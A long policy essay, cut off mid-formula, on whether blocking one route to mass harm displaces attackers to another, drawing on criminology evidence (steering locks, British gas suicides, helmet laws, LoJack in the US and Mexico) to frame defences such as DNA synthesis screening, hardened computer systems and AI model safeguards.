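# Does blocking one route to catastrophe push attackers to another?

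## What displacement and diffusion of benefits mean

Governments often try to prevent violence by making one dangerous thing harder to get. For example, a rule might require companies that make DNA to order to check the buyer and the requested sequence before shipping. Someone who wanted that DNA for an attack might then give up, or might turn to another supplier, method or kind of attack. If they switch, the rule has cost money and changed only the form of the danger. Criminologists call this shift displacement and have debated it since the 1970s, mostly in relation to burglary, car theft and vandalism. They have also described an opposite effect, diffusion of benefits, in which guarding one target reduces crime against unguarded targets too.

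### Changing the setting instead of the offender

Both ideas belong to situational crime prevention, which tries to reduce crime by changing the settings and tools that make it possible rather than the people who might commit it. In *Situational Crime Prevention*, Clarke (1997) defines it as measures that target highly specific forms of crime, change the immediate environment as systematically and permanently as possible, and make the crime harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable in the eyes of a wide range of offenders. For example, two researchers proposed different measures for two kinds of burglary in one British city. Burglars after cash or jewellery mostly worked on foot in older housing near the centre, while burglars after televisions drove to newer suburbs and needed somewhere discreet to park.

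The American criminologist C. Ray Jeffery introduced "crime prevention through environmental design" in 1971, arguing that criminal justice had failed partly because it ignored the places where crimes happen. A year later the architect Oscar Newman published his case for "defensible space". He argued that residents of large public housing blocks with many unwatched entrances could not tell neighbours from strangers, and he drew up designs to reduce anonymity and escape routes. In Britain, the Home Office Research Unit, the government's criminology department, was getting discouraging results from its studies of how to reform offenders. It did find, however, that whether a youth ran away from a hostel or training school seemed to depend more on how the institution was run than on the youth's personality or background. This suggested that everyday settings might produce ordinary crime in the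 same way, and Ronald Clarke and his colleagues built situational prevention on that idea in a series of papers around 1980. The American work came first, but by Clarke's account it reached Britain too late to have prompted theirs.

Environmental design now means the branch of situational prevention that works through the layout of buildings, streets and systems. Situational prevention also includes management and legal measures, such as training bar staff to keep drunk customers from driving. Target hardening means making a particular target physically or technically harder to attack, for example with a security screen or better software.

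### Six ways a blocked crime can move

Thomas Reppetto set out the standard typology of displacement in a 1976 article. Andresen (2010), in *Displacement*, lists Reppetto's five forms as territorial, temporal, tactical, target and functional. In these forms, a blocked offence moves, respectively, to another place, time, method, target or type of crime. Robert Barr and Ken Pease added a sixth form in 1990, perpetrator displacement, in which the offence moves to another offender.

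- Place: four London Underground stations installed cameras, and some thefts and robberies moved to nearby stations without them, according to a 1980 study summarised by Hesseling, in *Displacement*, a review of 55 studies.
- Time: a publicity campaign in Plymouth urged drivers to lock their cars. Hesseling reports some evidence that car crime shifted to the early hours of the morning.
- Target: Britain made steering locks compulsory on new cars at the start of the 1970s. In 1969 about one stolen car in five was new, and by 1973 only about one in twenty, but thieves took older cars instead and the overall theft rate barely moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 49* calls this one of the few documented cases in which displacement wiped out most of the gain.
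- Method: London post offices put up screens between cashiers and customers. Robberies dropped from 266 in 1982 to 21 in 1985, though Hesseling notes that more robbers tried threatening staff with guns through the screen, and usually failed.
- Crime type: police patrols in busy places might turn pickpockets into shoplifters, to take the example in EUCPN's *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022), a briefing from the European Crime Prevention Network.
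- Offender: police arrest a drug dealer and somebody else takes over the corner.

Offender displacement differs from the other types because no single person changes course. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement*, a guide for police, excludes it for that reason and calls it replacement. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes an example at the port of Rotterdam, where employees became involved in cocaine trafficking after the port tightened its security. For anyone trying to reduce total harm, it matters little whether the same person continues or a new one takes over.

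Several forms can also occur together. A burglar may change neighbourhood, technique and hour. The boundaries between forms are not firm either. In *The Crime Displacement Hypothesis* (1981), Gabor used "spatial" displacement for a shift from homes that had joined a burglary prevention scheme to homes in the same area that had not. On Andresen's definitions, that is target displacement.

A more serious problem is that Reppetto never fully defined displacement, as Barnes points out in *Defining and Optimizing Displacement*. One well-known study of burglars counted a man as displaced only if he would normally go on to commit another offence the same day. At the other extreme, Barnes imagines young criminals who rob convenience stores because bank vaults became too hard to crack years before they started. They have never tried a vault and know nobody who has. Barnes would allow this as "generational"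 displacement, and shows that displacement can be impossible, inevitable or anything in between, depending on how it is defined.

A broad definition of displacement seems right for attacks that could kill very large numbers of people. Such attacks may take months or years to prepare, so a definition limited to the same day would miss nearly all relevant cases. A government also wants to know whether the total danger fell, regardless of who the attackers are.

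### Why displacement looked inevitable

The early pessimism rested on what Gabor describes as a "hydraulic" model of the offender. Biological, psychological, economic or social pressures drive a person to crime, and obstacles such as locks and lights deflect the pressure without reducing it. On this view, the offender will find another target, since modern life offers plenty of other things to steal or break. Clarke and Weisburd's *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, the 1994 paper that gave diffusion its name, traces this model to a long-standing bias in criminology. Most theories tried to explain why some people become criminals, and they implied that the setting could affect the pattern of crime but never its volume.

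Gabor tested the idea on a property-marking scheme in Nepean, a township near Ottawa. Households engraved an identification number on their belongings and put warning stickers on their doors. Over the next eighteen months, burglars broke into none of the participating homes and committed 34 burglaries at the others. Displacement probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the households that later joined already had less than half the burglary rate of the rest before the scheme began, 1.65 per thousand homes each quarter against 3.64. Residential burglary as a whole kept rising, a little more slowly than before, though chance could explain the slowdown. Gabor found statistical support for a shift between homes but acknowledged that the earlier difference accounted for at least part of it.

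The theoretical case for displacement also has a weakness. Andresen, following the criminologist Steven Lab, breaks it into four assumptions: offenders need to commit a certain number of crimes, much as a diabetic needs insulin at any price; they are willing to change place, time and method; they act rationally; and alternatives exist. The third assumption undermines the conclusion, because an offender who moves when a crime becomes riskier or less rewarding is weighing risk against reward, and must stop at some level of risk. An offender who didn't weigh them would have no reason to leave the original target.

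This is a good argument against the inevitability of displacement, but it doesn't establish how high the risk must go or whether any affordable measure could raise it that far. The insulin assumption is implausible for a teenager who vandalises buses, but less obviously wrong for someone who has organised a life around a cause. Hamilton-Smith's *Anticipated Consequences* cites research in which offenders with longer and more serious criminal careers were more likely to displace and more flexible when they did.

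Barnes found hardly anyone in the recent literature who held the pessimistic view. Supporters of situational prevention were raising the objection themselves in order to refute it. The evidence mostly supports them. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* and found that displacement was the exception.

### Diffusion of benefits

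Clarke and Weisburd argued that concern about displacement had led researchers to overlook its reverse, diffusion of benefits. They defined this as the spread of a measure's good effects beyond the places, people, crimes or periods it targeted, excluding effects that the measure's direct action readily explains. For example, when police closed down a red-light district in north London, burglary and car theft in the area also fell, probably because the people committing them no longer had a reason to visit. Clarke and Weisburd call that a side effect rather than diffusion.

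They proposed two mechanisms. The first is deterrence, in which offenders fear getting caught because they know that something has changed but overestimate how far it reaches. A bus company in the north of England fitted working cameras to two double-deckers in a fleet of 80 and dummy cameras to three more, and vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet. The company had taken one of the camera buses round local schools, and the cameras had led to some well-publicised arrests, so the children knew about the cameras but not which buses had them. Similarly, when telephone companies introduced Caller-ID in parts of New Jersey, annoying calls fell by about 20 percent although only 1 or 2 percent of customers had the device.

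Discouragement, the other mechanism, occurs when a crime seems to take more effort or bring less reward, even if offenders fear arrest no more than before. On one British housing estate, burglars had been breaking into homes for the cash in coin-fed gas and electricity meters. A prevention project replaced the meters only in homes that had already been burgled, yet the risk of burglary fell across the entire estate, probably because burglars could no longer count on finding a meter with money in it and breaking in at random stopped being worth the trouble. After Australian banks made their branches harder to rob in the late 1980s, robberies of shops, petrol stations and betting shops fell too, perhaps because robbers concluded that robbery in general was no longer worthwhile.

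These cases suggest diffusion, but they call for caution because none of the studies was designed to look for it. The evaluators noticed it by chance and then inferred what offenders must have been thinking. The same events can also support opposite readings. Clarke and Weisburd cite falls in crime at London Underground stations near those with new cameras as possible diffusion. But a study in Hesseling's review, apparently of the same cameras and by a co-author of the report Clarke and Weisburd cite, found displacement to nearby stations.

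Deterrence of this kind can also wear off. When New York put extra police on the subway at night in 1965, robberies dropped by day as well, but Hesseling records that the effect faded after about eight months. It works only if offenders don't know the real coverage, meaning the share of targets or suppliers the defence protects. A patient attacker might investigate that, which schoolchildren are unlikely to do.

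Designers of modern defences have nonetheless adopted the idea. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists "strategic ambiguity" as a goal for DNA security, which means keeping attackers unsure which suppliers would let a dangerous order through. In Clarke and Weisburd's terms, this strategy deliberately tries to produce diffusion by deterrence.

### Catastrophic pathways

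A catastrophic pathway is a sequence of steps by which someone could cause mass harm. Broadly, a person forms the intention, acquires knowledge and materials, produces a weapon or gains control of a system, and uses it. Most defences block a single step. A defence achieves more when more pathways include the step it blocks, which is why Monrad and colleagues call synthetic DNA and RNA a "chokepoint" for governing biotechnology.

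The defence at that chokepoint is synthesis screening, which means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the people who place them, before anything is made or shipped. Its coverage is incomplete. For instance, NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that a new American policy applies to federally funded science but not yet to everyone else. A second defence, and the one most like the bank screen and the steering lock, is for owners of hospitals, power grids and other networks to make their computer systems harder to break into. The third is safeguards on AI models, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its output and controlling who may use it.

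*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on biological threats, covers AI models and synthesis screening together in a chapter on prevention, and has separate chapters on detection, response and resilience. The division matters here because displacement is mainly a problem for prevention. A defence such as a vaccine or clean indoor air limits harm from more than one route, so an attacker may gain much less by switching routes.

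### Three possible outcomes

A defence that stops attacks at the step it protects can make would-be attackers give up, redirect some of them and so leave a smaller net gain, or redirect them to something worse. Criminologists similarly call displacement "benign" if the new crime does less harm than the old one and "malign" if the move makes matters worse.

A little arithmetic shows what separates the outcomes. Suppose a defence blocks *N* attempts, each with an expected harm of *h* (the chance of success times the damage). A fraction *d* of the attackers switch to an alternative with expected harm *k*. The harm prevented is then

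*N* × (*h* − *d* × *k*),

plus whatever diffusion adds. If a measure stops 100 thefts and 50 equally serious ones appear elsewhere, *d* is one half and half the benefit survives. If everyone moves but the alternative is far less harmful, the defence is still worth having. But if the alternative is ten times as harmful, the defence does net damage as soon as more than one attacker in ten switches to it. Research on ordinary crime has a fair amount to offer on *d* and much less on *k*; CREST found that evaluations seldom compared the harm a measure prevented with the harm it displaced. For shoplifting and burglary the omission is tolerable. With catastrophic attacks *k* could decide the matter.

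Judging a real defence therefore takes several steps. An analyst first predicts whether attackers would move, and where, from what the blocked route offered them and what the alternatives would require. Where there are enough events, the analyst then measures whether attackers did move. The rates found for ordinary crime provide a starting estimate, which the analyst can adjust for more committed attackers using the record of terrorism. It makes sense to consider synthesis screening, hardened computers and guarded AI models one at a time only after these steps, and then to ask what can be concluded about attacks so rare that there may never be enough of them to count.

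## Predicting whether attackers will move

An offender who weighs risk against reward will give up at some point. To predict where that point lies and what the offender will do instead, criminologists mostly use the rational choice perspective, which Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke developed in the 1980s. It treats a crime as a means to something the offender wants, such as money, excitement, status or a way to get home. It assumes only limited rationality. *Opportunity Makes the Thief* (Felson and Clarke 1998), a paper for the British Home Office, describes an offender who thinks before acting, perhaps only for a moment and with poor information. The offender considers a few immediate risks and rewards and mostly ignores remote ones, including eventual punishment.

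### What offenders compare

The analysis has to start from a narrow category of crime, because people can commit the same legal offence for different purposes. A joyrider wants a car with good acceleration. A thief who strips cars may prefer an older one whose parts sell well, and someone who only wants to get home takes whichever car is most convenient. If all three cars became impossible to steal, these people would have different alternatives, and there is no reason to expect them to react the same way.

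Cornish and Clarke called the features that offenders compare "choice-structuring properties". *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement* (Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott, 1989) lists those that matter for theft, including the number of targets and how easily the offender can reach them, the skill, planning, equipment and time required, the physical danger, the need for violence, the likely cash, the need to find a buyer, and the risk of punishment. Displacement is likely only between crimes with similar properties. The paper's deliberately crude example is a broker who can no longer profit from insider trading. The broker probably won't take up mugging, but might turn to another kind of fraud if it is easy and safe enough, or to an honest career.

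On this account, displacement depends much more on how the next-best option compares with giving up than on how badly the offender wanted to commit the original crime. Suppose that, after allowing for effort and risk, a teenager values stealing a motorcycle at 10 points, stealing a car at 2, and walking home at 3. If motorcycle theft is blocked, the teenager walks home, despite having strongly preferred to steal the motorcycle. But if cars become a little easier to steal, and the value of stealing one rises to 4, the teenager steals a car instead. A small change in the alternative can therefore turn no displacement into complete displacement, at least among people with similar preferences.

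Two crimes can look almost identical but require very different skills. After the London Underground modified its ticket machines to reject fake 50p coins, fake £1 coins began to appear. Different people were probably responsible, although officials thought the same fraud had moved to a coin that was harder to detect. Felson and Clarke recount that any schoolchild could make the 50p fakes, while the £1 fakes took metalworking skill and equipment and turned up at stations that had not had the earlier problem. There were fewer than 3,500 of the £1 fakes a month, against nearly 95,000 of the 50p fakes at their height, so even if the same people were responsible, the new fraud was less than 4 percent of the size of the old one.

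To predict displacement, an analyst can therefore ask how close the nearest substitute is, how long the motive will last, and whether the attacker can see what is unguarded. Visibility matters because offenders choose based on what they believe about their options, and those beliefs may be wrong.

### Helmets and motorcycle theft

West Germany required riders of faster motorcycles to wear helmets from January 1976 and extended the rule to lower-powered machines in July 1978, but it only introduced on-the-spot fines in August 1980. The law was meant to improve road safety, but it unexpectedly reduced theft, because anyone riding a stolen motorcycle without a helmet now stood out. Theft rates had not changed while the rules carried no penalty. Once there were fines, thefts fell every year, from 153,153 in 1980 to 54,208 in 1986.

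Mayhew and colleagues found no convincing rival explanation for the fall in motorcycle thefts. The number of young people was declining, but that should have reduced other thefts too, and those rose by 21 percent over the same years. Nor did thefts fall because more people owned motorcycles and fewer needed to steal one, since registrations did not increase after 1980. Thefts had also fallen after helmet laws elsewhere. In London, motorcycle thefts dropped from 5,280 to 3,997 in the year after the law took effect in June 1973.

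To decide where displaced thieves might have gone, Mayhew and colleagues considered four reasons for stealing a motorcycle: to sell it or its parts, to keep it, to joyride, or to make a single journey. People who steal for sale or long-term use usually plan ahead and could bring a helmet, so the helmet law should mostly have stopped joyriders and people who wanted a ride home. For them the obvious substitutes were cars, and perhaps bicycles, since many of the "motorcycles" were mopeds. Robbing somebody for the taxi fare would also get a person home, but Mayhew and colleagues left robbery out of their search because it requires confrontation and possibly violence.

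Felson and Clarke print the yearly figures, of which these are every second year:

| Year | Motorcycle thefts | Car thefts | Bicycle thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 153,153 | 64,131 | 358,865 |
| 1982 | 134,735 | 78,543 | 453,850 |
| 1984 | 90,008 | 72,170 | 376,946 |
| 1986 | 54,208 | 70,245 | 301,890 |

In 1986 there were about 99,000 fewer motorcycle thefts than in 1980, about 6,000 more car thefts and 57,000 fewer bicycle thefts. Even if displacement caused all the growth in car theft, that growth offset only 6 percent of the fall in motorcycle theft. Mayhew and colleagues doubted that displacement caused the whole increase, because car theft had grown by a similar amount in the seven years before the fines.

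By 1982, motorcycle thefts had fallen by 18,000 and car thefts had risen by 14,000. Those figures alone would suggest that more than three quarters of the thefts had moved to cars, but car thefts later declined while motorcycle thefts were still falling fast. The early rise in bicycle theft was five times as large as the fall in motorcycle theft, so most of it must have had a cause other than thieves switching from motorcycles. Bicycle figures are also less reliable, because household insurance stopped covering bicycles around 1983 or 1984, which gave owners less reason to report a theft.

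A more serious weakness is that the researchers used the theory to decide where to look for displacement. Thefts of things other than motorcycles rose from 1.86 million to 2.26 million, an increase four times as large as the number of motorcycle thefts prevented. If some frustrated riders took up shoplifting, the study could not have detected it. Shoplifting seems unlikely to satisfy somebody who wanted a fast ride, but that judgment relies on the theory, so it isn't independent evidence for it.

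The case is impressive mainly because the obstacle was so small. A helmet is cheap and legal to carry, so any thief who thought ahead could have brought one. Thefts still fell by nearly two thirds, which Mayhew and colleagues take as a sign that most thieves were acting on impulse. This is good evidence that minor inconvenience prevents unplanned crime, but it shows almost nothing about how people who plan would respond.

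### The British gas case

Taking a motorcycle for a ride is a casual act. In *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, Clarke and Mayhew (1988) had already studied suicide, which has a much more serious motive. Between 1963 and 1975, the yearly number of suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 to 3,693, while suicides kept rising in most other European countries. During those years, the gas industry gradually removed carbon monoxide from the household supply as it changed to cheaper fuels. Domestic gas accounted for about 40 percent of suicides in 1963 and hardly any by 1975.

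*The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) examined England and Wales and Scotland separately, and found that gas suicides fell markedly in every age and sex group as the carbon monoxide content of gas fell. The timing makes a causal link likely. But other suicides generally increased, and markedly so in some groups, which raises the question of whether people who would have used gas switched to other methods.

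According to the national totals in Felson and Clarke's paper, annual gas suicides in England and Wales fell by 1,857 from 1963 to 1970, while all other suicides rose by only 83. If large numbers of people had been switching methods, other suicides should have risen much more during this period. From 1970 to 1977, gas suicides fell by another 503 and other suicides rose by 507, so the overall total barely changed. Someone who saw only the second period could reasonably conclude that displacement was complete.

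Unemployment may also explain the later rise. *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain* (Kreitman and Platt, 1984) reported that suicide fell between 1962 and 1971 even though unemployment rose, contrary to earlier British experience and to recent trends in other developed countries. Kreitman and Platt suggested that the change in the gas supply accounted for the anomaly. When they excluded suicides by gas, the correlation between unemployment and suicide from 1955 to 1980 was +0.88, which could mean that other suicides rose because economic conditions were getting worse. But two series that both rise over 25 years will correlate strongly whether or not one affects the other, and the correlation for 1964 to 1974 was lower, at +0.70. Kreitman and Platt thought the relation was complex and probably largely indirect.

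The change of gas seemed to have less effect on suicide totals in Scotland and the Netherlands, which led to further dispute. In *Crime as Opportunity* (1989), Clarke and Mayhew replied that other forms of suicide had coincidentally risen there at the same time and hidden the benefit. They may be right, but the question is hard to settle from totals, because a rise in other methods looks the same whether people have switched or more people are in distress for unrelated reasons.

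England and Wales remain the better evidence because other suicides hardly changed during the years when gas suicides fell most. From 1963 to 1977, other suicides rose by a quarter as much as gas suicides fell. That is a rough upper limit on switching, unless other suicides would otherwise have declined. Complete displacement is very hard to reconcile with these figures. They indicate that most people who would have used gas did not switch methods, though some may have. Clarke and Mayhew went further and concluded that blocking opportunities need not cause displacement even for deeply motivated acts.

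Clarke and Mayhew explain the result much as they would explain a theft. They argue that people choose suicide when moral restraints weaken and a means is available that is not too difficult or repugnant. For many people, the remaining means were evidently too difficult or too repugnant. A later review, *Suicide prevention by limiting access to methods*, concludes more conditionally that restrictions can work where substitution is less likely, and in combination with psychological and social support.

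### Motives that pass and motives that last

The gas case also shows that a strong motive can be brief. A suicidal crisis may be overwhelming and still pass. If it passes before the person finds another means, the obstacle has prevented that death. A joyrider's motive is far weaker, but it may also pass by the next day. An obstacle that only delays either act can therefore prevent it.

Delay achieves much less when the motive lasts. A thief who lives off stealing cars will still need money next week, and has time to look for another source. Researchers who ran a large policing trial in Bogotá later drew a similar distinction to explain why some crimes there seemed to move and others did not. But Felson and Clarke argue that even committed offenders adjust. They say drug users get by on smaller amounts or less agreeable drugs when supplies shrink, and a bank robber may have to accept a lower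 income. They support the claim about drug users with research on how consumption varies over a user's life, but rely on plausibility for the claim about bank robbers.

Commitment also varies among people whom outsiders would lump together. When police and road closures ended most street prostitution in Finsbury Park, the north London red-light district mentioned earlier, researchers found little evidence that the women had moved to nearby streets. Many had regarded the work as a relatively easy way to make a living and seem to have given it up when it became harder. Someone who assumed that sex workers were desperate or addicted would have wrongly predicted that they would move.

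The low rate of switching in the gas case, which involved people in short crises, is therefore a poor guide to attacks that take months to prepare. Anyone who has kept working on such a plan has already kept the motive for longer than most crises last. An added delay might still help, because long preparation gives people time to lose interest or fall out with their accomplices.

### Hidden trackers in American cities

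LoJack is a radio device about the size of a pack of cards that installers hide inside a car. It sends no signal until the owner reports a theft. The company then activates it remotely, and trackers follow the signal to the car. The device has its own battery, and no sticker or visible antenna reveals it. According to the company, police recover 90 percent of stolen cars that have the device within 24 hours of the report.

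LoJack is useful for studying what happens when offenders can't see who has protection. Thieves can't avoid the equipped cars, so buying the device doesn't make an owner's own car less likely to be stolen. If thieves become more cautious, every car owner in the city benefits, which economists call a positive externality. A visible precaution such as a deadbolt may instead lead a burglar to choose a neighbor's house.

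Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, measured LoJack's effect on crime. The system had started in Massachusetts in 1986, reached South Florida in 1988 and served twelve markets by the end of 1994, so they could relate changes in theft to when and where it arrived. Car theft fell sharply in central cities and less in the rest of the state, while other crimes did not change appreciably. Thieves therefore do not seem to have moved to the suburbs or taken up another kind of crime on any large scale. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, reports that theft rates fell by 50 percent in Boston after the system arrived, 35 percent in Newark and almost 20 percent in Los Angeles and Long Beach.

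Only around 2 percent of cars had the device, which makes falls of this size puzzling. A thief who takes one car at random has a 1 in 50 chance of picking an equipped one, and that hardly seems enough to stop anybody. The likely answer is that much car theft is a repeated business. Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, models a "chop shop", a workshop that buys stolen cars and breaks them up for parts. Each car it handles carries some probability *P* of leading the police to its door, so its chance of staying undiscovered after *q* cars is

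(1 − *P*)^*q*.

If 2 percent of cars have trackers and every tracker leads to the shop, then *P* is 0.02. The chance of staying undiscovered after 50 cars is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent, so a busy shop will probably be discovered even though trackers are rare.

Hidden protection at low coverage works best against people who offend often. Someone who needs to succeed only once, and tries only once, faces the 2 percent risk rather than the 64 percent, and is therefore harder to deter. This matters because some proposals for screening DNA orders take LoJack as a model.

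There are other reasons for caution about the American results. LoJack did not choose its markets at random and needed the cooperation of the police, so it may have arrived when a city was already paying more attention to car theft. The figures for individual cities show only how much theft fell after the system began, and other causes may have contributed. Trackers may also have reduced theft by helping police imprison thieves and close chop shops, which would reduce theft of unequipped cars even if no thief worried about which cars had a tracker.

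The market will provide too little hidden protection, even when it is excellent value, because people don't buy much of something that mostly protects their neighbours. Ayres and Levitt estimated that in high-crime areas an additional LoJack was worth up to 15 times its cost to society, but that the buyer received less than 10 percent of the benefit.

### Visible trackers in Mexico

In Mexico, thieves could tell which cars were likely to have the same device. Ford agreed to be LoJack's only Mexican customer for a period and installed it free in certain new models, starting in the state of Jalisco in 2001 and adding three more states in 2002. By 2003 the programme included nine models. The trackers were hidden, but Ford's dealers advertised the equipped models heavily in the local media. A thief needed to know only the model, its approximate age and the state.

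Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records of thefts from 1999 to 2004, broken down by state, model, year of sale and year of theft. He compared each group of cars with its own past, allowing for trends in each state, the ages of the cars and lasting differences between models. The usual comparison, between states with the programme and states without it, would have been unreliable because thieves might move from the first to the second. Ford charged the same price everywhere, so buyers had little reason to cross a state border to obtain or avoid a tracker. The models Ford chose for the programme had also shown no unusual change in theft beforehand.

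His main estimates are below. The standard error measures an estimate's uncertainty, and the true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate.

| Cars | Yearly thefts before | Estimated change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipped Ford models in LoJack states | 247 | −119 | 2 |
| Other models in LoJack states | 3,873 | −298 | 236 |
| The same Ford models in other states | 42 | +22 | 5 |
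| Other models in other states | 824 | +42 | 49 |

Theft risk fell by 48 percent for cars equipped with LoJack. In states without LoJack, thefts of the same models rose by 52 percent, and these 22 additional thefts equal 18 percent of the 119 prevented. The risk for these models rose by 156 percent in states whose capitals were within 320 kilometres of a LoJack state's capital, but Gonzalez-Navarro found no statistically significant change in states farther away.

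Where the thefts moved is more informative than how many moved. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear sign that thieves who could no longer take a Ford minivan in Mexico City switched to other vehicles there, even ones of the same general type. He attributes this to the market for stolen parts. A buyer who needs a door for a particular Ford can't use one from a Nissan, so the closest substitute was the same Ford in a neighbouring state. Physical distance mattered, but less than whether the stolen car had the parts buyers needed.

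The 18 percent figure is much less certain than it looks, because it includes only the displacement that Gonzalez-Navarro could detect. For other models in the LoJack states, the best estimate is a fall of 298 thefts, but the data are also consistent with a rise of about 165, which would be more than all the thefts the trackers prevented. Thefts of other models outside those states could also have risen by more than 100. The standard error for equipped cars is probably too small, because only four states had the system, but different versions of the analysis still put the fall in thefts of those cars at roughly 40 to 50 percent.

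Gonzalez-Navarro's own earlier draft shows how much estimates of displacement can depend on the analysis. In 2008 he estimated that thefts of equipped cars fell by 55 percent, and concluded that thefts in neighbouring states had replaced most of those prevented. In the version published five years later, he again found that thefts had moved to neighbouring states, but put displacement at about one fifth.

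The data also cover only insured cars, though Gonzalez-Navarro found no sign that the programme changed how many owners bought insurance. They show where a dealer sold a car but not where the owner kept it. To look for shifts to other crimes, he had only yearly conviction totals for each state. Convictions for kidnapping and drug offences did not change. Convictions for theft rose by about 10 percent, but chance could explain an increase of that size. If it was not chance, LoJack may have helped to catch car thieves, or car thieves may have turned to other kinds of theft. Any displacement would also put people at risk, because more than half of vehicle thefts in Mexico involve a gun.

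The two countries also differed in policing, in the market for parts and in how the company sold the device, so comparing them is weaker evidence than an experiment that changed only visibility. The results still fit what one would expect. Theft fell for everybody in America, where thieves could not tell which cars had the device, while in Mexico, where they could, some of the theft moved to identical cars across the state border.

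The Mexican programme also became less visible over time, by accident. Ford paid for only the first year of tracking, after which about 60 percent of owners renewed, and nobody could tell from the outside which cars were still tracked. The programme reduced the risk of theft by 51 percent in a car's first year on the road and by 44 percent in its second, so most of the deterrence remained after coverage fell sharply. Perhaps thieves never learned that the service could lapse. Gonzalez-Navarro suggests another possibility, that the first few percent of coverage produce most of the deterrence. That would be very good news for a defender who can't protect everything, but evidence from one programme isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

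Such a bluff can wear off, as the effect of extra police on the New York subway did. According to Felson and Clarke, when Britain introduced the breathalyser, drunk driving fell much more than the real chance of getting caught justified. Drivers gradually discovered that police seldom stopped anyone, and drunk driving began to rise again.

### Where the account predicts badly

Rational choice theory explains all these cases, which is partly a reason to distrust it. Felson and Clarke say that offenders will displace only when the benefits of doing so outweigh the costs. This can't be shown false unless somebody measures the costs and benefits separately from the behaviour. In the gas case, the explanation came after the result. An analyst in 1960 with a list of choice-structuring properties might easily have decided that determined people had several substitutes and predicted little change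 in the total. The same analyst might have dismissed a helmet law as useless against theft, since any thief can carry a helmet.

The Mexican study contains a clearer failed prediction. Gonzalez-Navarro's 2008 draft included a formal model in which different car models were substitutes, so protecting some could increase thefts of the rest. The published results contained no good evidence of this. Thieves did move to a close substitute, which fits the general idea, but the analyst had to know about the trade in parts to identify it. The list of properties has no weights for them, so two careful people could fill it in for the same crime and disagree about where offenders would go.

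Offenders may also have more options than the theory's supporters tend to assume. Barnes cites research describing offenders as highly mobile and flexible generalists. If so, the broker who would never consider mugging is unusual among criminals, and studies that look only at similar crimes, as the German one did, will miss some displacement.

The oldest objection is that opportunity has little to do with violence. For many years theorists treated fights and assaults as expressive, meaning that they release anger and serve no purpose. Verbora, in *Rational Choice Theory*, a chapter in an open criminology textbook, also finds the theory hardest to apply to violent crimes that do not seem rational. Felson and Clarke argue that even a stupid fight makes sense to the participants at the time. For example, a drinker returns from the toilet to find his chair taken, feels that he looks weak in front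 of others, and tries to recover his standing. They also cite laboratory studies in which young men responded less aggressively to an insult when more women and middle-aged people were present.

This reply shows that settings affect violence, but not that the drinker compared his options. If recovering one's pride counts as a benefit, almost any act will pass as rational. But the objection is a smaller problem for predicting displacement than it seems. A man who loses his temper in a pub is unlikely to cross town and hit a stranger because someone stopped him. Even if expressive violence is hard to describe as a calculation, it may be easy to prevent without displacement because the anger fades.

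Ideological offenders may plan carefully, choose efficient means and learn from failure, so the theory describes their methods well, but the usual assumptions about how punishment deters people fail. Someone who expects to die, or who welcomes a trial as publicity, won't respond much to the risk of punishment, and the motive may last for years. Effort, skill and the chance of failure still constrain such a person, so a defence that makes an attack harder to complete should have more effect than one that only makes arrest more likely. What the attacker does next depends on the purpose of the attack. A person fixated on one particular politician may have no acceptable substitute, while someone who wants to kill as many people as possible could accept several.

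## Measuring whether crime moved

Predictions about where offenders will go can be wrong, so they need to be checked against what offenders did. This is difficult because evaluators rarely see a crime move. They see offences fall in one place and perhaps rise in another, and have to estimate what both numbers would have been without the preventive measure.

### From a fall in crime to a net effect

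An evaluator first checks whether the measure reduced crime in the protected area. If offences there didn't fall, or fell only as much as they did elsewhere, the measure apparently blocked nothing, so there is nothing to displace. Under the procedure in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Be alert to unexpected benefits*, the analyst then stops.

The evaluator next chooses a buffer area, the unguarded surroundings in which to look for displacement or diffusion. *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for police from the US Justice Department's COPS Office, sets three conditions. The evaluator must have a reason to expect offenders to go there, the buffer's size must be in proportion to the protected area, and no other crime-prevention measure should be operating in it. Most evaluators use the surrounding streets, but a buffer doesn't have to be a place. If police clear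 a subway system, the buffer could be the city's buses. If gates close the alleys behind a row of houses, it could be burglaries through the front door.

The evaluator also needs a control area to estimate roughly what would have happened without the measure. It should resemble the protected area but be unaffected by the measure or its side effects. These requirements conflict because the most similar places are often next door. If the whole district is similar, the evaluator can draw two rings around the protected area, using the inner one as the buffer and the outer one as the control. Otherwise it is safer to average several controls well away from the protected area and the buffer. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives the example of thefts from cars in downtown Charlotte, where a rail line running through the parking lots made the thefts easier. If police guard one lot, the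 buffer should include its neighbours and a more distant lot on the same line. The control lots should be off the line and far enough away that thieves are unlikely to switch to them.

The evaluator then counts offences in all three areas before and after the measure began. The net effect is the number of offences prevented in the protected area, minus any that moved to the buffer or plus any prevented there.

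### The weighted displacement quotient

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *The geographical movement of a crime*, describe a way to express the change in the buffer relative to the change in the protected area, which they used to evaluate burglary schemes in England. They call it the weighted displacement quotient. If *A* is the number of offences in the protected area, *B* the number in the buffer and *C* the number in the control, and 0 and 1 mark the periods before and after, the quotient is

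(*B*₁/*C*₁ − *B*₀/*C*₀) / (*A*₁/*C*₁ − *A*₀/*C*₀).

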